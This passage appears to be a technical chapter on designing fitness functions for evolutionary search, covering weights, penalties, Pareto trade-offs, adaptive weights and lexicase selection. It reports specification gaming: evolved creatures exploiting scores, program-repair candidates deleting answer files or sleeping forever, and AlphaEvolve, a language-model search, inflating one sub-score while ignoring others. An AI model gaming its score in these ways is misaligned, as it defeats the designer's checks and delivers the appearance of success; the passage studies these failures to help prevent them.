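A designer can also correct the measure itself. Lehman and colleagues give the example of Peter Krcah, who evolved simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally a run produced a tall tower that stood still, because a tall body has a high centre of gravity without jumping.

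Krcah then removed this advantage by changing the score to measure how far off the ground the block that started lowest got. A tower that stood still now scored almost nothing. The new runs produced some very tall creatures that scored nearly ten times higher than before. Lehman and colleagues describe each as a long, thin pole with a few large blocks at the top. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up into the air.

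Both scores increase with the height of the body, which explains why the correction led to another tall creature. The centre of gravity of an upright pole is about half its length above the ground, and when the pole tips over, its foot can rise by nearly its full length. A longer body therefore raises the maximum of both scores, and the formula does not penalize length. Krcah's second score ruled out the motionless tower he had seen, but still allowed creatures to gain height by being tall.

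A designer could have found this loophole without running a simulation, by working out how a tall creature that only falls over would score. A score based on the lowest point of the *whole* body at each moment would be low for both creatures, since the tower never leaves the ground and the falling pole always has one end near it. That score might still have had loopholes. When Karl Sims evolved jumping in his own simulator, some creatures knocked two of their corners together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Their whole bodies left the ground, so the new score would have rewarded them fully.

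### When adding tests does work

Shuffling the mushrooms worked because networks could learn the items and because, after the shuffle, learning scored better than alternating. In GenProg's reruns, the new tests ruled out the wrong patches, but the reruns still failed because the search had no repair it could reach. New tests have to make the unwanted solution score worse than the wanted one, and the search needs a route to the wanted one on which each step satisfies *wg* > *b* or comes close.

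Closing a loophole is easier when the search was already producing good candidates and the loophole merely beat them. Lehman and colleagues describe two more cases of this kind from program repair. In one, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then received a perfect score. In the other, the designers limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. Lehman and colleagues say that in all their repair cases, changing the score or forbidding certain actions eventually led to properly improved programs. They don't say how many rounds this took, and people are more likely to submit a story that ended well.

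The plateau returns when a program has several bugs, because a patch that fixes one may not make any complete test pass. Varaminybahnemiry, Galasso and Sahraoui (2022), in *Social Diversity for ATL Repair*, faced this problem in programs that convert one kind of data model into another. They kept the tests unchanged and added a second objective, which favours patches that address errors few others in the population address. In effect, this raises the value of the tests that most candidates fail. On 71 faulty programs with up to five errors each, the search found better patches, and found them sooner, with the added objective.

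Before writing more tests, a designer can estimate *g* and *b* by making one or two plausible partial repairs to the evolved candidate by hand, then running the original and repaired versions on the old and new tests. If a partial repair passes no new test, the tests need to be smaller or to give partial credit. If it passes some but still scores worse overall than the original, the designer can change the weights or use a method such as lexicase selection, which doesn't add the test results together. It also helps to keep some of the new tests out of the score, because passing a test is weaker evidence that the solution does what the designer wants once the search selects on that test. Smith and colleagues could measure how far the patches fell short only because they had a second set of tests that GenProg never used.

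## Setting the weights

In *Evolving three-dimensional Lego structures*, Pablo Funes (2001) evolved a table out of Lego bricks. The table had to be ten bricks tall, cover a target area and hold a 50-gram weight anywhere on its surface. Among tables that did all this, the one with the fewest bricks was best. His score rose in steps, giving a structure between 1 and 2 points while it was too short, between 2 and 3 once it was tall enough but covered only part of the area, and so on. The search dealt with the requirements in that order, building upwards first and then broadening the top.

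Funes's first attempt failed to cover the whole area, and he names several causes in *Problems defining the fitness function*. Mutations tended to change a large part of the structure, which made fine adjustments difficult. His set had no 1×1 bricks, which are the obvious way to fill a small gap. The scores were also too close together, so the algorithm selected structures with 1.9 and 2.0 points almost equally often.

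To increase the selective pressure, Funes replaced the score with its exponential, which turned a raw score of about 4.8 into 123.74. If an algorithm chooses parents in proportion to their scores, a candidate with 2.0 points gets about 5 per cent more offspring than one with 1.9, and the exponential raises that advantage to 10.5 per cent. The exponential makes a bigger difference at higher scores, where the advantage of 4.9 over 4.8 rises from 2 per cent to the same 10.5 per cent.

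The search still didn't achieve full coverage, and Funes got his successful run after relaxing the requirement to 96 per cent of the area. Rescaling the score exponentially keeps candidates in the same order, so it can only make selection favour a better table more strongly once one exists. Coarse mutations and missing bricks seem the most likely reasons the search didn't produce such a table, and rescaling couldn't fix either, although Funes doesn't report testing these causes separately.

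Changing the weights is a different kind of repair, because it can reverse the order of two candidates.

### When the weights matter

If one candidate brings every term in the cost function to its lowest possible value, any candidate that doesn't will have a higher total under every set of positive weights, because at least one of its terms is higher and none are lower. The designer can then choose the weights purely to help the search. For the faulty sorting program, the full repair ranks first whatever positive weights the tests have, and the weights only determine whether selection accepts the half-repaired version along the way.

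The weights decide the result when no candidate can satisfy every term. Suppose a recogniser in the retina task should be small as well as accurate, and that ignoring a certain pixel causes eight mistakes while reading it takes five connections. The best recogniser reads the pixel if the penalty for a connection is less than 1.6 times the penalty for a mistake, and ignores it if the penalty is higher.

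The weights also matter if the computing budget runs out before the search reaches the full solution. Selection favours the mutations that raise the score most, so the search tends to improve terms first if they have large weights or are easy to improve. Terms that have small weights and are hard to improve are the most likely to be unfinished when the run stops.

### Weighting yes and no answers

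Repeating the yes images in the test suite removes the plateau in the retina task. A *class weight*, which makes every image of one kind count for more, has the same effect and lets the designer adjust the size of the steps.

With a weight of 3, the 64 yes images are worth 192 points, as much as the 192 no images. Always answering yes and always answering no each score 192 of the 384 points, or 50 per cent. A recogniser that reads only the left half can now do better by answering yes to every valid left pattern. It gets all 64 yes images and 128 of the no images right, for 320 points, or 83.3 per cent.

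| Weight on yes images | Best constant answer | Uses the left half only | Uses both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 83.3% | 100% |
| 10 | 76.9% | 92.3% | 100% |

Any weight above 1 creates a slope, and a weight of 2 makes the two steps equal. Above 3, both steps shrink because a recogniser that always answers yes already earns most of the points. If the designer scores candidates on random samples, the smaller steps are also harder to distinguish from sampling noise.

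No class weight helps with XOR, for the same reason that doubling the yes images doesn't. A weight of 3 on the yes images raises the best score possible without using the right half from 50 to 75 per cent, but a recogniser that always answers yes also scores 75. Someone who didn't recalculate the baseline could mistake the rise for progress.

Designers also use class weights when they trust some test cases more than others. *EvoSpex* (Molina, Ponzio and colleagues, 2021) evolves statements about what must be true after a piece of Java code has run. It collects valid examples by running the code and makes invalid ones by altering the results. An altered result can be valid by accident, so the score gives the valid examples more weight. Equal weights would push the search harder towards statements that reject correct behaviour.

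### Terms on different scales

A weight multiplies the value of a term, so its effect depends on the term's units. Suppose a designer scores programs by their accuracy, between 0 and 1, minus their running time in milliseconds. A program that is right 95 per cent of the time and takes 200 milliseconds scores −199.05. A version that skips an input, is right half the time and takes 199 milliseconds scores higher, at −198.5. The designer set no explicit weight, but measuring time in milliseconds made one millisecond count as much as the whole range of accuracy.

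Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, part of its guidance for AlphaEvolve as of 2026, warns about this problem. AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search in which a language model writes the changes to the candidate programs. Google Cloud advises users to divide each measure by its value for the starting program, so that all of them begin at 1, and then apply weights. If the 200-millisecond program is the starting point, each extra millisecond now lowers the score by 0.005. The loss of accuracy lowers it by 0.47, as much as 95 extra milliseconds would, so the version that skips an input scores lower than the one that uses it.

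The cost function then depends on the starting program. If that program is right only 1 per cent of the time, dividing by 0.01 multiplies accuracy by a hundred, and the search may accept very long running times for small gains in accuracy. The designer still has to check the resulting trade-off between running time and accuracy.

Google Cloud also recommends stretching the final score if good candidates have scores that differ only by tiny amounts, such as 0.0000001 and 0.00000001. The language model receives the scores when it writes new candidates, and may not treat such a difference as meaningful. Like Funes's exponential, stretching keeps the candidates in the same order.

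Another page of the guidance, Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, covers a score made of three weighted sub-scores. AlphaEvolve may find a way to increase one of them and ignore the other two. Google Cloud recommends lowering the weight of that sub-score. It also suggests calculating the total for a few possible outcomes beforehand, and expects calibration to take two or three trial runs. The page gives no experimental results, so it is not evidence of how often the problem occurs or how well the remedy works. Lowering the weight also does little if the sub-score has no upper limit, because at half the weight the search only has to raise the sub-score twice as far to outweigh everything else. Capping the sub-score would firmly limit its contribution to the total.

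Equal weights can favor the worse answer when the terms differ in importance, as the output bits of an arithmetic circuit do. Sekanina and Vasicek, in *Approximate Circuit Design by Means of Evolvable Hardware*, evolved circuits that add two binary numbers, using two different cost functions. One counts the wrong output bits over all possible inputs, and the other adds up the numerical differences between the circuit's answers and the right ones. The sum of two three-bit numbers has four bits, worth 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the right answer is 8, or 1000 in binary, an output of 0000 has only one wrong bit but is off by 8, while an output of 0111 has four wrong bits but is off by 1.

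When Sekanina and Vasicek allowed enough gates for a perfect adder, both cost functions led to circuits of the same size, 12 gates for adding two three-bit numbers. This is expected when a single candidate can meet every term. But the search was much harder when the cost function used numerical differences. With 20 gates available, all the runs that counted wrong bits found a perfect adder, after 0.2 million evaluations on average. Only 46 per cent of the runs that used numerical differences found one, and those needed 36 million evaluations on average.

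The choice of cost function also changed the result when circuits had fewer gates than a perfect adder needs. The best ten-gate circuit from the runs that counted bits was wrong on 15 per cent of inputs, and its errors averaged 6.4 and reached 8. The best ten-gate circuit from the runs that used numerical differences was wrong more often, on 25 per cent of inputs, but never by more than 1. A circuit can achieve this by joining the two lowest input bits with an OR gate instead of adding them, so that 1 + 1 comes out as 1 instead of 2. This leaves out the part of addition that matters least. Across all the circuits with too few gates, Sekanina and Vasicek found that errors were on average about four times as large when the search counted bits as when it used numerical differences. A designer could use the bit count to find a working adder quickly and switch to numerical differences if gates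 are scarce.

### Penalties

A penalty subtracts points for breaking a rule. Suppose a motor controller gains 10 points for speed by letting the motor run 3 degrees too hot. If the penalty is *w* points per degree, the controller loses 3*w* points, so overheating lowers its score only if *w* is greater than 10/3, or about 3.33. At a weight of 3, the controller still gains one point overall, and selection favours overheating as it would any other improvement.

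The weight rules out every violation only if it exceeds the largest gain per degree among all controllers the search might find. If another controller gains 40 points by running 6 degrees too hot, the weight has to be more than 6.67. The designer rarely knows the largest gain per degree. The first evolved solution that breaks the rule gives a lower bound on the weight, but the next may give a higher one.

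Google Cloud describes the same problem in AlphaEvolve, where the search may reach a higher total by ignoring a constraint. It advises increasing the penalty weight substantially and, if that doesn't work, adding a sentence to the problem description stating that solutions which break the constraint are invalid regardless of their score. That sentence would have no effect on random mutations, but it can work in AlphaEvolve because a language model writes the candidates.

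What the penalty measures also matters. If it only counts broken rules, a candidate that runs the motor 3 degrees too hot could run it 30 degrees too hot without a larger penalty. Aickelin (2010) instead measured the amount of violation when evolving work rosters in *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems*. He considered a roster that breaks two constraints by four shifts each much worse than one that breaks three constraints by one shift each, whereas a count would rank the second roster worse.

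A very heavy penalty can also keep the search from reaching a good solution, because it eliminates candidates that break a rule slightly but could lead to one. Aickelin got very poor results with fixed penalty weights, but weights that changed during the run had done better in a pilot study. In one version, he started with a high weight to push the population towards rosters that met the constraints, then lowered it as more rosters did. He also describes the opposite approach, which starts with a low weight and raises it until the search finds a roster that breaks no constraint.

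### Tie-breakers

Many tasks have a coarse main objective, such as the number of games won. The search can't use it to rank programs that win the same number of games. A designer can add a finer measure, such as the share of possible points scored, but the search may then favor programs that score more points over programs that win more games.

Suppose program A wins six games with 0.4 of the possible points, and program B wins five with 0.9. If the score is wins plus *w* times the share of points, a weight of 1 gives A 6.4 and B 5.9, so the program with more wins comes first. A weight of 3 gives A 7.2 and B 7.7, so the search would favour programs that score more points but win fewer games.

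For this pair, any weight below 2 gives the right order. Other pairs can differ more in points, since one program could in principle win six games with almost no points while another wins five with nearly all of them. Google Cloud uses the same formula as an example and recommends a weight below 1. Any difference in the points term is then worth less than one win, so points can't make up for a lost game.

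The same rule works for circuit size. If a network can have at most 200 connections and each mistake carries a penalty of 1, any penalty below 0.005 per connection makes size a tie-breaker. Size then can't change the ranking of candidates that differ on the main objective. But on the retina plateau, where the candidates tie, size alone determines the ranking, and the network with no connections ranks first.

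Funes's stepped score has a similar structure. Each requirement is worth one point, and progress on a later requirement can't make up for an earlier one that is incomplete. This sets the order of importance without further weights, but it depends on the search being able to complete the steps in that order. If a wide top required a different kind of base, a search that had already built a tall, narrow column might have to start again.

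### What no weighted sum can select

When designers find that the search neglects one term, they usually raise its weight. In some tasks, this only makes the search neglect a different term.

Suppose the cost function has two errors, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. The best candidates form a *trade-off curve*, on which one error can fall only if the other rises. Engineers call it a Pareto curve. Let the curve be the quarter circle

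*x*² + *y*² = 1

with no candidates below it. The curve bulges away from the origin, where both errors would be zero. A candidate that divides its effort equally has *x* = *y* = 0.71, so it gets rid of less than a third of each error. At the ends of the curve, a candidate eliminates one error completely and does nothing about the other.

With both weights set to 1, the balanced candidate has a weighted sum of 1.41 and each end point has a sum of 1. If the weight on *x* is doubled, the balanced candidate's sum is 2.12, the sum for the end point with *x* = 0 is 1, and the sum for the other end point is 2. No choice of positive weights gives the balanced candidate the lowest sum. Its sum, 0.71(*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>), would have to be smaller than both *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, and therefore smaller than their average, which is impossible because the average is 0.5(*w*<sub>1</sub>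 + *w*<sub>2</sub>).

The same holds for every other point between the ends. The best candidate stays at one end until the two weights are equal, then jumps to the other, so changing the weights only changes which term the search ignores. A perfect search would do this too, so the cause is a wrong preference in the cost function, not a plateau.

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, give a geometrical argument for the general rule that changing the weights can reach all parts of a trade-off curve only if the curve is convex, which here means bending towards the origin. On the curve (1 − *x*)² + (1 − *y*)² = 1, for example, equal weights select a candidate with both errors at 0.29. Doubling the weight on *x* lowers *x* to 0.11, as the designer would hope, and raises *y* to 0.55.

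Das and Dennis explain that even on a convex curve, evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced candidates, because each weighting selects the point where the curve has a particular slope. A designer who tries nine weightings may get eight similar solutions and one very different one. A sudden jump like this could mean that the curve bulges outwards, that it bends very little over a long stretch, or that the search failed to find the candidates in between.

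If the designer can write a balanced candidate by hand, scoring it is a useful test of the weighted sum. If the candidate loses to one end point or the other under every weighting the designer tries, the weighted sum is probably the wrong formula, assuming the designer prefers the balanced candidate. But if a unit of either error does the same harm wherever it occurs, the end point is the better solution.

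### Other ways to combine the terms

One alternative is to raise each error to a power before adding. *A note on weighted criteria methods for compromise solutions in multi-objective optimization* (Athan and Papalambros, 1996) studies generalised formulas that keep the convenience of weights but can reach candidates on curves that bulge outwards. On the quarter circle, squaring isn't enough, because every candidate then has a total of 1 when the weights are equal. With fourth powers, the balanced candidate has a total of 0.5 and each end point has a total of 1.

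Another alternative is to score a candidate only by its largest error.

| Formula | *x* = 0, *y* = 1 | *x* = *y* = 0.71 | *x* = 1, *y* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Sum, *x* counts double | 1 | 2.12 | 2 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Largest error | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |

The largest-error rule works with weights too. If *x* counts double, the best candidate has 2*x* = *y*, at *x* = 0.45 and *y* = 0.89. The designer can reach any point between the ends by changing the weights.

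Rawash and Turton (2022), in *Evolutionary algorithms for multi-center solutions*, used the reverse of this rule to construct solutions in supergravity, a theory of gravity, that resemble black holes. They needed two charges to be large, so they maximised whichever was smaller. If they had maximised the sum, one very large charge could have made up for a tiny one. They used the rule in a preliminary optimisation that supplied the starting point for their evolutionary search.

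The drawback of the largest-error rule is that improving any term except the worst one doesn't change the score. With pass-or-fail tests, the largest error is 1 until a candidate passes all of them, so a program that fails one test scores the same as one that fails a hundred. A single faulty or impossible test would give every candidate the same score. The rule is most useful with a few graded terms, all of which the search can improve.

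A designer can also take a term out of the sum and make it a *hard constraint*, which a candidate must satisfy to be accepted. *A Merit Function Approach for Evolution Strategies* (2018) mentions that this is known as the "death penalty" among evolutionary algorithms. On the quarter circle, requiring *y* to be at most 0.5 and minimising *x* gives *x* = 0.87, and other limits give other points on the curve. In an example from Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*, a program has to keep shops in stock while holding the inventory within a budget, and it gets a large negative score if it exceeds the budget. Google Cloud adds that users may have to run several experiments with different limits to see the whole trade-off.

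Hard constraints suit requirements that no gain elsewhere should offset. For AlphaEvolve, Google Cloud recommends checking each program for forbidden operations, such as access to the operating system, and giving no score to any program that contains one. But a hard constraint gives no credit to candidates that nearly meet it. If every candidate in the first generation violates it, they all tie, and the search has to find an acceptable one by luck. Funes first required his table to cover the entire surface, then lowered the threshold to 96 per cent. A penalty that grows with the size of the violation can guide the search towards the limit, with the hard constraint applied only when the designer accepts a final solution.

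### Weights that adapt during the run

A designer can have the algorithm raise the weight of whatever the population keeps failing, instead of choosing the weights in advance. Eiben and van Hemert (1999) describe this method, *stepwise adaptation of weights*, in *SAW-ing EAs*. *Evolutionary Algorithms for the Satisfiability Problem* (Gottlieb, Marchiori and Rossi, 2002) explains how it works on a logic puzzle in which the search must set a list of variables to true or false so that many conditions all hold. Each condition is a term with a starting weight of 1. After every 250 evaluations, the algorithm raises the weight of each condition that the current best candidate fails.

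The faulty sorting program, for example, is scored on 100 order tests and 5 contents tests. While the program that returns an empty list is the best candidate, it fails all five contents tests, so their weight rises with each update. If each update adds 1, the weight reaches 3 after two updates, which is above the 2.67 that the half-repaired program needs to be accepted. The half-repaired program then scores 101 points against 100 for the empty list, and the designer didn't have to know the threshold.

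The next update raises the weights of the tests that the half-repaired program fails, eight on order and two on contents. The empty list passes those eight order tests, so it now scores 108 and leads again until the half-repaired program overtakes it three updates later. Neither program can lead indefinitely, so the search has repeated chances to move away from both. The fully repaired program passes every test and would have the highest score at any point in the run.

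Eiben and van Hemert acknowledge that redefining the score means redefining the problem. The scores get worse in the short term, but in their experiments the final results were better. They worked on constraint satisfaction problems, in which the aim is to satisfy every constraint at once. If a solution exists, it scores best under any positive weights, so changing the weights during the run can't change the goal.

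*A conflict based SAW method for constraint satisfaction problems* (Shalom, Avigal and Unger, 2009) traces the method to hill-climbing programs, which improve a single candidate step by step. The method is still used outside evolutionary search. The solver in *Massively Parallel Continuous Local Search for Hybrid SAT Solving on GPUs* (2023) runs many searches in parallel, counts how many leave each constraint unsatisfied, and gives more weight to constraints that have often been unsatisfied during the search.

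Eiben, Jansen and colleagues let the weights evolve in *Solving CSPs using self-adaptive constraint weights*. Each candidate carried its own weights along with its proposed solution, and mutation could change both. A candidate can therefore improve its score by lowering the weight of a constraint it violates, without fixing the violation.

To stop candidates from gaining an advantage by lowering their own weights, the algorithm was changed to compare them using the same weights. For each constraint, it takes the largest weight among the competing candidates and applies it to all of them. If one candidate has lowered the weight of a constraint to 1 and its rival has a weight of 30, a violation by either is weighted at 30. A low weight therefore helps only when all the competitors have it.

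Eiben and colleagues' algorithm solved all the easier test problems and some of those in the range where problems typically have only one solution. They conclude that candidates didn't succeed by lowering their weights. They left the comparison with other ways of setting weights for later work, so the experiment doesn't show that evolved weights are better than fixed ones.

Adaptive weights are riskier when the designer's weights reflect a real preference. *Adapting the Fitness Function in GP for Data Mining* (Eggermont, Eiben and van Hemert, 1999) tested the method on programs that classify data records. The method improved results when all types of misclassification had the same weight and made them worse when the weights differed. A likely reason is that the algorithm raises the weight of any record the best program gets wrong, including records the designer had marked as unimportant.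 If no program can classify every record correctly, the adapted weights gradually replace the designer's choice of which mistakes to accept.

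## Selecting candidates without adding the terms together

A weighted sum, whether its weights are fixed or adaptive, reduces a candidate's results to one number, which can hide a rare skill. Suppose candidate A passes the first nine of ten tests and candidate B passes only the tenth. With equal weights, A scores 9 and B scores 1, so A wins every comparison between them. But B may be the only candidate that uses a certain input channel, and if it leaves no offspring, the search has to discover that ability again.

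B wins only if test 10 has more weight than the other nine tests combined, in which case A loses every comparison. Some selection rules use the result of each test separately, so both A and B can leave offspring.

### Lexicase selection

Spector (2012), in *Assessment of Problem Modality by Differential Performance of Lexicase Selection*, applied this method to what he calls modal problems, where a program has to do qualitatively different things in different circumstances. Each time the algorithm needs a parent, it follows these steps, which Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector set out in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019):

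1. It starts with the whole population and puts the tests in a random order.
2. It takes the first test and discards every candidate that does worse on it than the best one.
3. It does the same with the next test, using only the candidates that remain.
4. It stops when one candidate is left. If several remain after the last test, it picks one of them at random.

With only A and B in the population, the first test determines which one becomes the parent. B is selected when test 10 comes first, which happens 1 time in 10. If there are 100 tests of the kind that A passes, B's chance falls to 1 in 101, so the number of tests for each behaviour still weights the selection. Extra copies of A don't lower B's chance, and with 99 copies of A and one B, lexicase still selects B 1 time in 10.

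If one candidate passes *g* tests that another fails, and fails *b* tests that the other passes, lexicase chooses it over the other with probability *g*/(*g* + *b*). The half-repaired sorting program passed three new tests but failed eight old ones, so a total score with equal weights always rejected it. Lexicase selects it over the empty list 3 times in 11, or 27 per cent, and nobody has to find the right weight. If a partial repair passes no new test and fails an old one, *g* is 0 and lexicase never selects it over the original. If two candidates get the same result on every test, lexicase chooses between them at random, so it can't make up for missing tests.

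Lexicase can help on a plateau, though. Suppose 99 recognisers in the retina task always answer no, and a new one answers yes for a single valid left pattern. All of them get 192 images right. If selection breaks ties in total score at random, the new recogniser becomes the parent 1 time in 100. Lexicase selects it half the time, because it is the only one right on eight images and the only one wrong on eight others. But lexicase is no more likely to select a recogniser that has learned two left patterns than one that has learned one. A quarter of the time, it also selects a recogniser that always answers yes over one that always answers no. The population therefore spreads out along the plateau without moving steadily toward the far end.

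A small population can lose B by chance. If B has a 1 in 101 chance at each selection and the algorithm draws 50 parents, B has no offspring in 61 per cent of generations. With 1,000 parents, this almost never happens. Lexicase has no parameters of its own, but *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) calls settings such as population size its "hidden" parameters.

### Implicit fitness sharing

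Implicit fitness sharing still adds up the scores from each test, but a test is worth less when more candidates pass it. In the simplest form, the candidates that pass a test split one point equally. With 99 copies of A and one B, each A earns 9/99, or about 0.09 points, and B earns 1. As B's descendants multiply, they split the point for test 10 among themselves. An A and a B earn the same amount when there are nine As for every B.

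B's protection still depends on the number of tests. With 100 tests of A's kind, each of the 99 As earns 1.01 points, slightly more than B. The protection also depends on A being common. If the population has one A and one B, A earns 9 points and B earns 1, so B loses a direct comparison as it did before.

Drawing parents in proportion to their shared scores is equivalent to picking a solved test at random and then picking at random among the candidates that pass it. Lexicase also starts with a random test, but uses the remaining tests to choose among the candidates that pass. Suppose candidate C passes test 10 and tests 1 to 5. When test 10 comes first, lexicase always favors C over B, while fitness sharing is equally likely to pick either.

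### Pareto selection

One candidate *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every term and better on at least one. Pareto selection keeps every candidate that no other candidate dominates. It keeps both A and B because each passes a test that the other fails, and adding more tests of the kind A passes wouldn't change that.

The table shows how often B becomes the parent under each rule. Under fitness sharing, the algorithm draws parents in proportion to their scores. Under Pareto selection, it picks at random among the candidates it has kept.

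| Rule | One A, one B | 99 As, one B | One A, one B, 100 tests of A's kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | Never | Never | Never |
| Lexicase | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 101 |
| Fitness sharing | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 101 |
| Pareto selection | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |

Pareto selection can also keep a balanced candidate that a weighted sum never selects. On the quarter-circle trade-off curve, where the two errors *x* and *y* satisfy *x*² + *y*² = 1, no candidate dominates another, so the one with both errors at 0.71 stays. Lexicase would never select it while the curve's end points are in the population, because it selects the candidate with *x* = 0 if it considers *x* first and the one with *y* = 0 if it considers *y* first. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) describes the candidates that lexicase can select as the boundaries of the Pareto set. With pass-or-fail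 tests, lexicase can select any candidate that no other dominates, because that candidate wins, or ties with candidates that have the same results, when all the tests it passes come first.

The main weakness of Pareto selection is that it may hardly select at all when there are many terms. If errors are independent and random, the chance that one candidate dominates another is 1/4 with two terms and about one in a million with 20. In a population of 1,000 with 20 terms, more than 99.9 per cent of the candidates would be undominated. Errors in real tasks are usually correlated, which makes domination more common, but using a separate term for each of 100 tests can still leave very little pressure to improve.

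Including size as a term causes another problem, because the rule then keeps a network with no connections however badly it performs. No candidate can be smaller, so only another empty network could dominate it.

NSGA-II, a widely used Pareto method, ranks candidates by successive layers of domination and breaks ties in favour of those in less crowded regions. Varaminybahnemiry and colleagues used it for program repair. Their reward for tackling neglected errors resembles fitness sharing, but NSGA-II keeps that reward separate from the other objectives.

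### Comparisons with tournament selection

Most comparisons of lexicase are with *tournament selection*, which draws a few candidates at random and makes the one with the best total score a parent. Helmuth and Abdelhady (2020), in *Benchmarking Parent Selection for Program Synthesis by Genetic Programming*, tested 21 selection rules on 12 programming problems, running each rule 100 times on each problem. They ranked the rules by the number of successful runs and averaged the ranks over ten of the problems. Lexicase had an average rank of 6.2 (lower is better), compared with 15.1 for fitness sharing and 15.2 for tournament selection. Choosing parents at random came last, at 18.9.

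Two Pareto methods had results of 14.6 and 18.0. Their names suggest that they used a candidate's age or size as a term, so these results don't show how well Pareto selection works with one term per test.

The problems come from *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) and include finding the smallest of four numbers and replacing the spaces in a text with line breaks. A run succeeds only if it produces a program that passes every training test and every test in a larger hidden set. This all-or-nothing standard suits a rule meant to preserve every skill a complete solution needs.

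Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector wanted to know whether lexicase succeeds because it selects *specialists*, candidates that do very well on some tests but have a poor total error. In one run they had examined, 45 solutions appeared in the same generation, all children of one parent. The parent and grandparent were both in the worst quarter of their generations by total error.

To test the idea, the researchers removed the candidates with the worst totals before selecting parents, keeping from 10 to 100 per cent of the population. On all eight problems they tried, lexicase found significantly fewer solutions as they removed more candidates. Tournament selection showed no significant trend on any problem. It rarely selects candidates with poor totals anyway, because one from the worse half can win only if all seven in the tournament come from that half. Without ties, that would happen 0.8 per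 cent of the time. Ties raised the rate to 3.3 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for lexicase.

The filter also reduced the variety of the population on most problems, which alone could explain the drop in success. But on a problem about averaging a list of numbers, success fell even though keeping fewer candidates increased variety. This supports the idea that the specialists themselves matter, although Helmuth and colleagues do not establish how a search combines them into a program that passes every test.

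Spector and Helmuth helped develop both lexicase and the benchmark, so results from other groups are useful. In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) compared the rules on symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Tournament selection was significantly worse than lexicase on two of three artificial problems when each generation used all the training data. With *down-sampling*, where each generation used only 10 per cent of the data, the two rules performed similarly, and tournament selection took about 40 per cent less time.

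The example of A and B suggests a reason. If each generation uses one random test out of ten, B has the better total in the generations that use test 10. The total favours different skills in different generations, somewhat as the random order does in lexicase. But every candidate in a generation faces the same sample, so B fails completely whenever the sample leaves out test 10, and its line can die out. Geiger and colleagues mention a more careful method, informed down-sampling, which uses the population's results to choose a more varied set of tests.

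They also warn that their result may not apply outside symbolic regression. For program synthesis, they cite *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) as evidence that lexicase does better than tournament selection even with down-sampling. In Helmuth and Abdelhady's comparison, lexicase with down-sampling had the best average rank, 2.2. Helmuth and Abdelhady attribute this to each generation needing less computation, which lets the search run for more generations with the same total computation.

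### Time, noise and graded errors

In the worst case, lexicase has to check every candidate on every test each time it selects a parent. With 1,000 candidates and 100 tests, choosing 1,000 parents could take 100 million checks, while adding up the totals for a tournament takes 100,000. The pool of candidates usually shrinks long before the last test. Helmuth and colleagues found that lexicase almost never needed more than a third of the tests on seven of their eight problems.

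When errors can take any value, two candidates rarely tie, so the first test alone decides which one becomes the parent. A version called *epsilon-lexicase* keeps every candidate whose error is within a set margin of the best. The margin is based on the median distance between the population's errors and their median. Geiger and colleagues used this version in their comparison.

Lexicase is also sensitive to wrong answers in the tests. If one of ten tests has the wrong required output, lexicase applies that test first in a tenth of selections, and if any candidates give the wrong output, it discards all the others. *Batch lexicase* reduces this effect by filtering candidates on their average result over a group of tests.

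### New random weights for every parent

*DALex* (Ni, Ding and Spector, 2024) gets nearly the same behaviour as lexicase from a weighted sum. To choose each parent, the algorithm draws a random importance score for every test from a normal distribution. It converts the scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each one and scaling the results to add up to 1. The candidate with the lowest weighted sum of errors becomes the parent.

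The standard deviation of the importance scores determines how much one test can dominate. If it is zero, all the weights are equal and A always wins. If it is 20, the largest weight is usually far greater than the others put together, so B wins nearly 1 time in 10. A weighted sum can preserve B, as long as the weights change from one parent to the next. But no set of positive weights can select the balanced candidate on the quarter circle.

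Ni and colleagues report how many of 100 runs succeeded on each of seven programming problems. Both methods succeeded at least 99 times on three of the problems, and the table shows the other four.

| Problem | Lexicase, all tests | DALex, all tests | Lexicase, a quarter of the tests | DALex, a quarter of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 91 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Replace Space with Newline | 12 | 15 | 66 | 68 |
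| Negative to Zero | 78 | 83 | 99 | 100 |
| Compare String Lengths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the differences between lexicase and DALex were significant, and down-sampling made a much larger difference than the choice between them. On Compare String Lengths, Ni and colleagues say that their system has great difficulty evolving programs that also pass the hidden tests, and changing how the algorithm selects parents did not reduce that difficulty.

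DALex was faster than lexicase, especially on image classification, with neural networks as candidates and 50,000 training images. For one type of network, lexicase took 29 hours and DALex took 9, with almost the same accuracy. As the networks approached perfect training scores, most images no longer distinguished between them, so lexicase had to go through more and more images to select one.

*Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* proposed a different shortcut, called plexicase, and reported that it beat lexicase on two problems with down-sampling. Ni and colleagues fixed a bug in the released down-sampling code and did not find this advantage. With a quarter of the tests, plexicase solved the Median problem in 60 of 100 runs, while lexicase solved it in every run.

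### Search by language models

Similar rules now appear in searches where a language model writes the changes. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) evolves the prompts that tell a language model how to do a task. In a separate call, a language model reads the record of what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.

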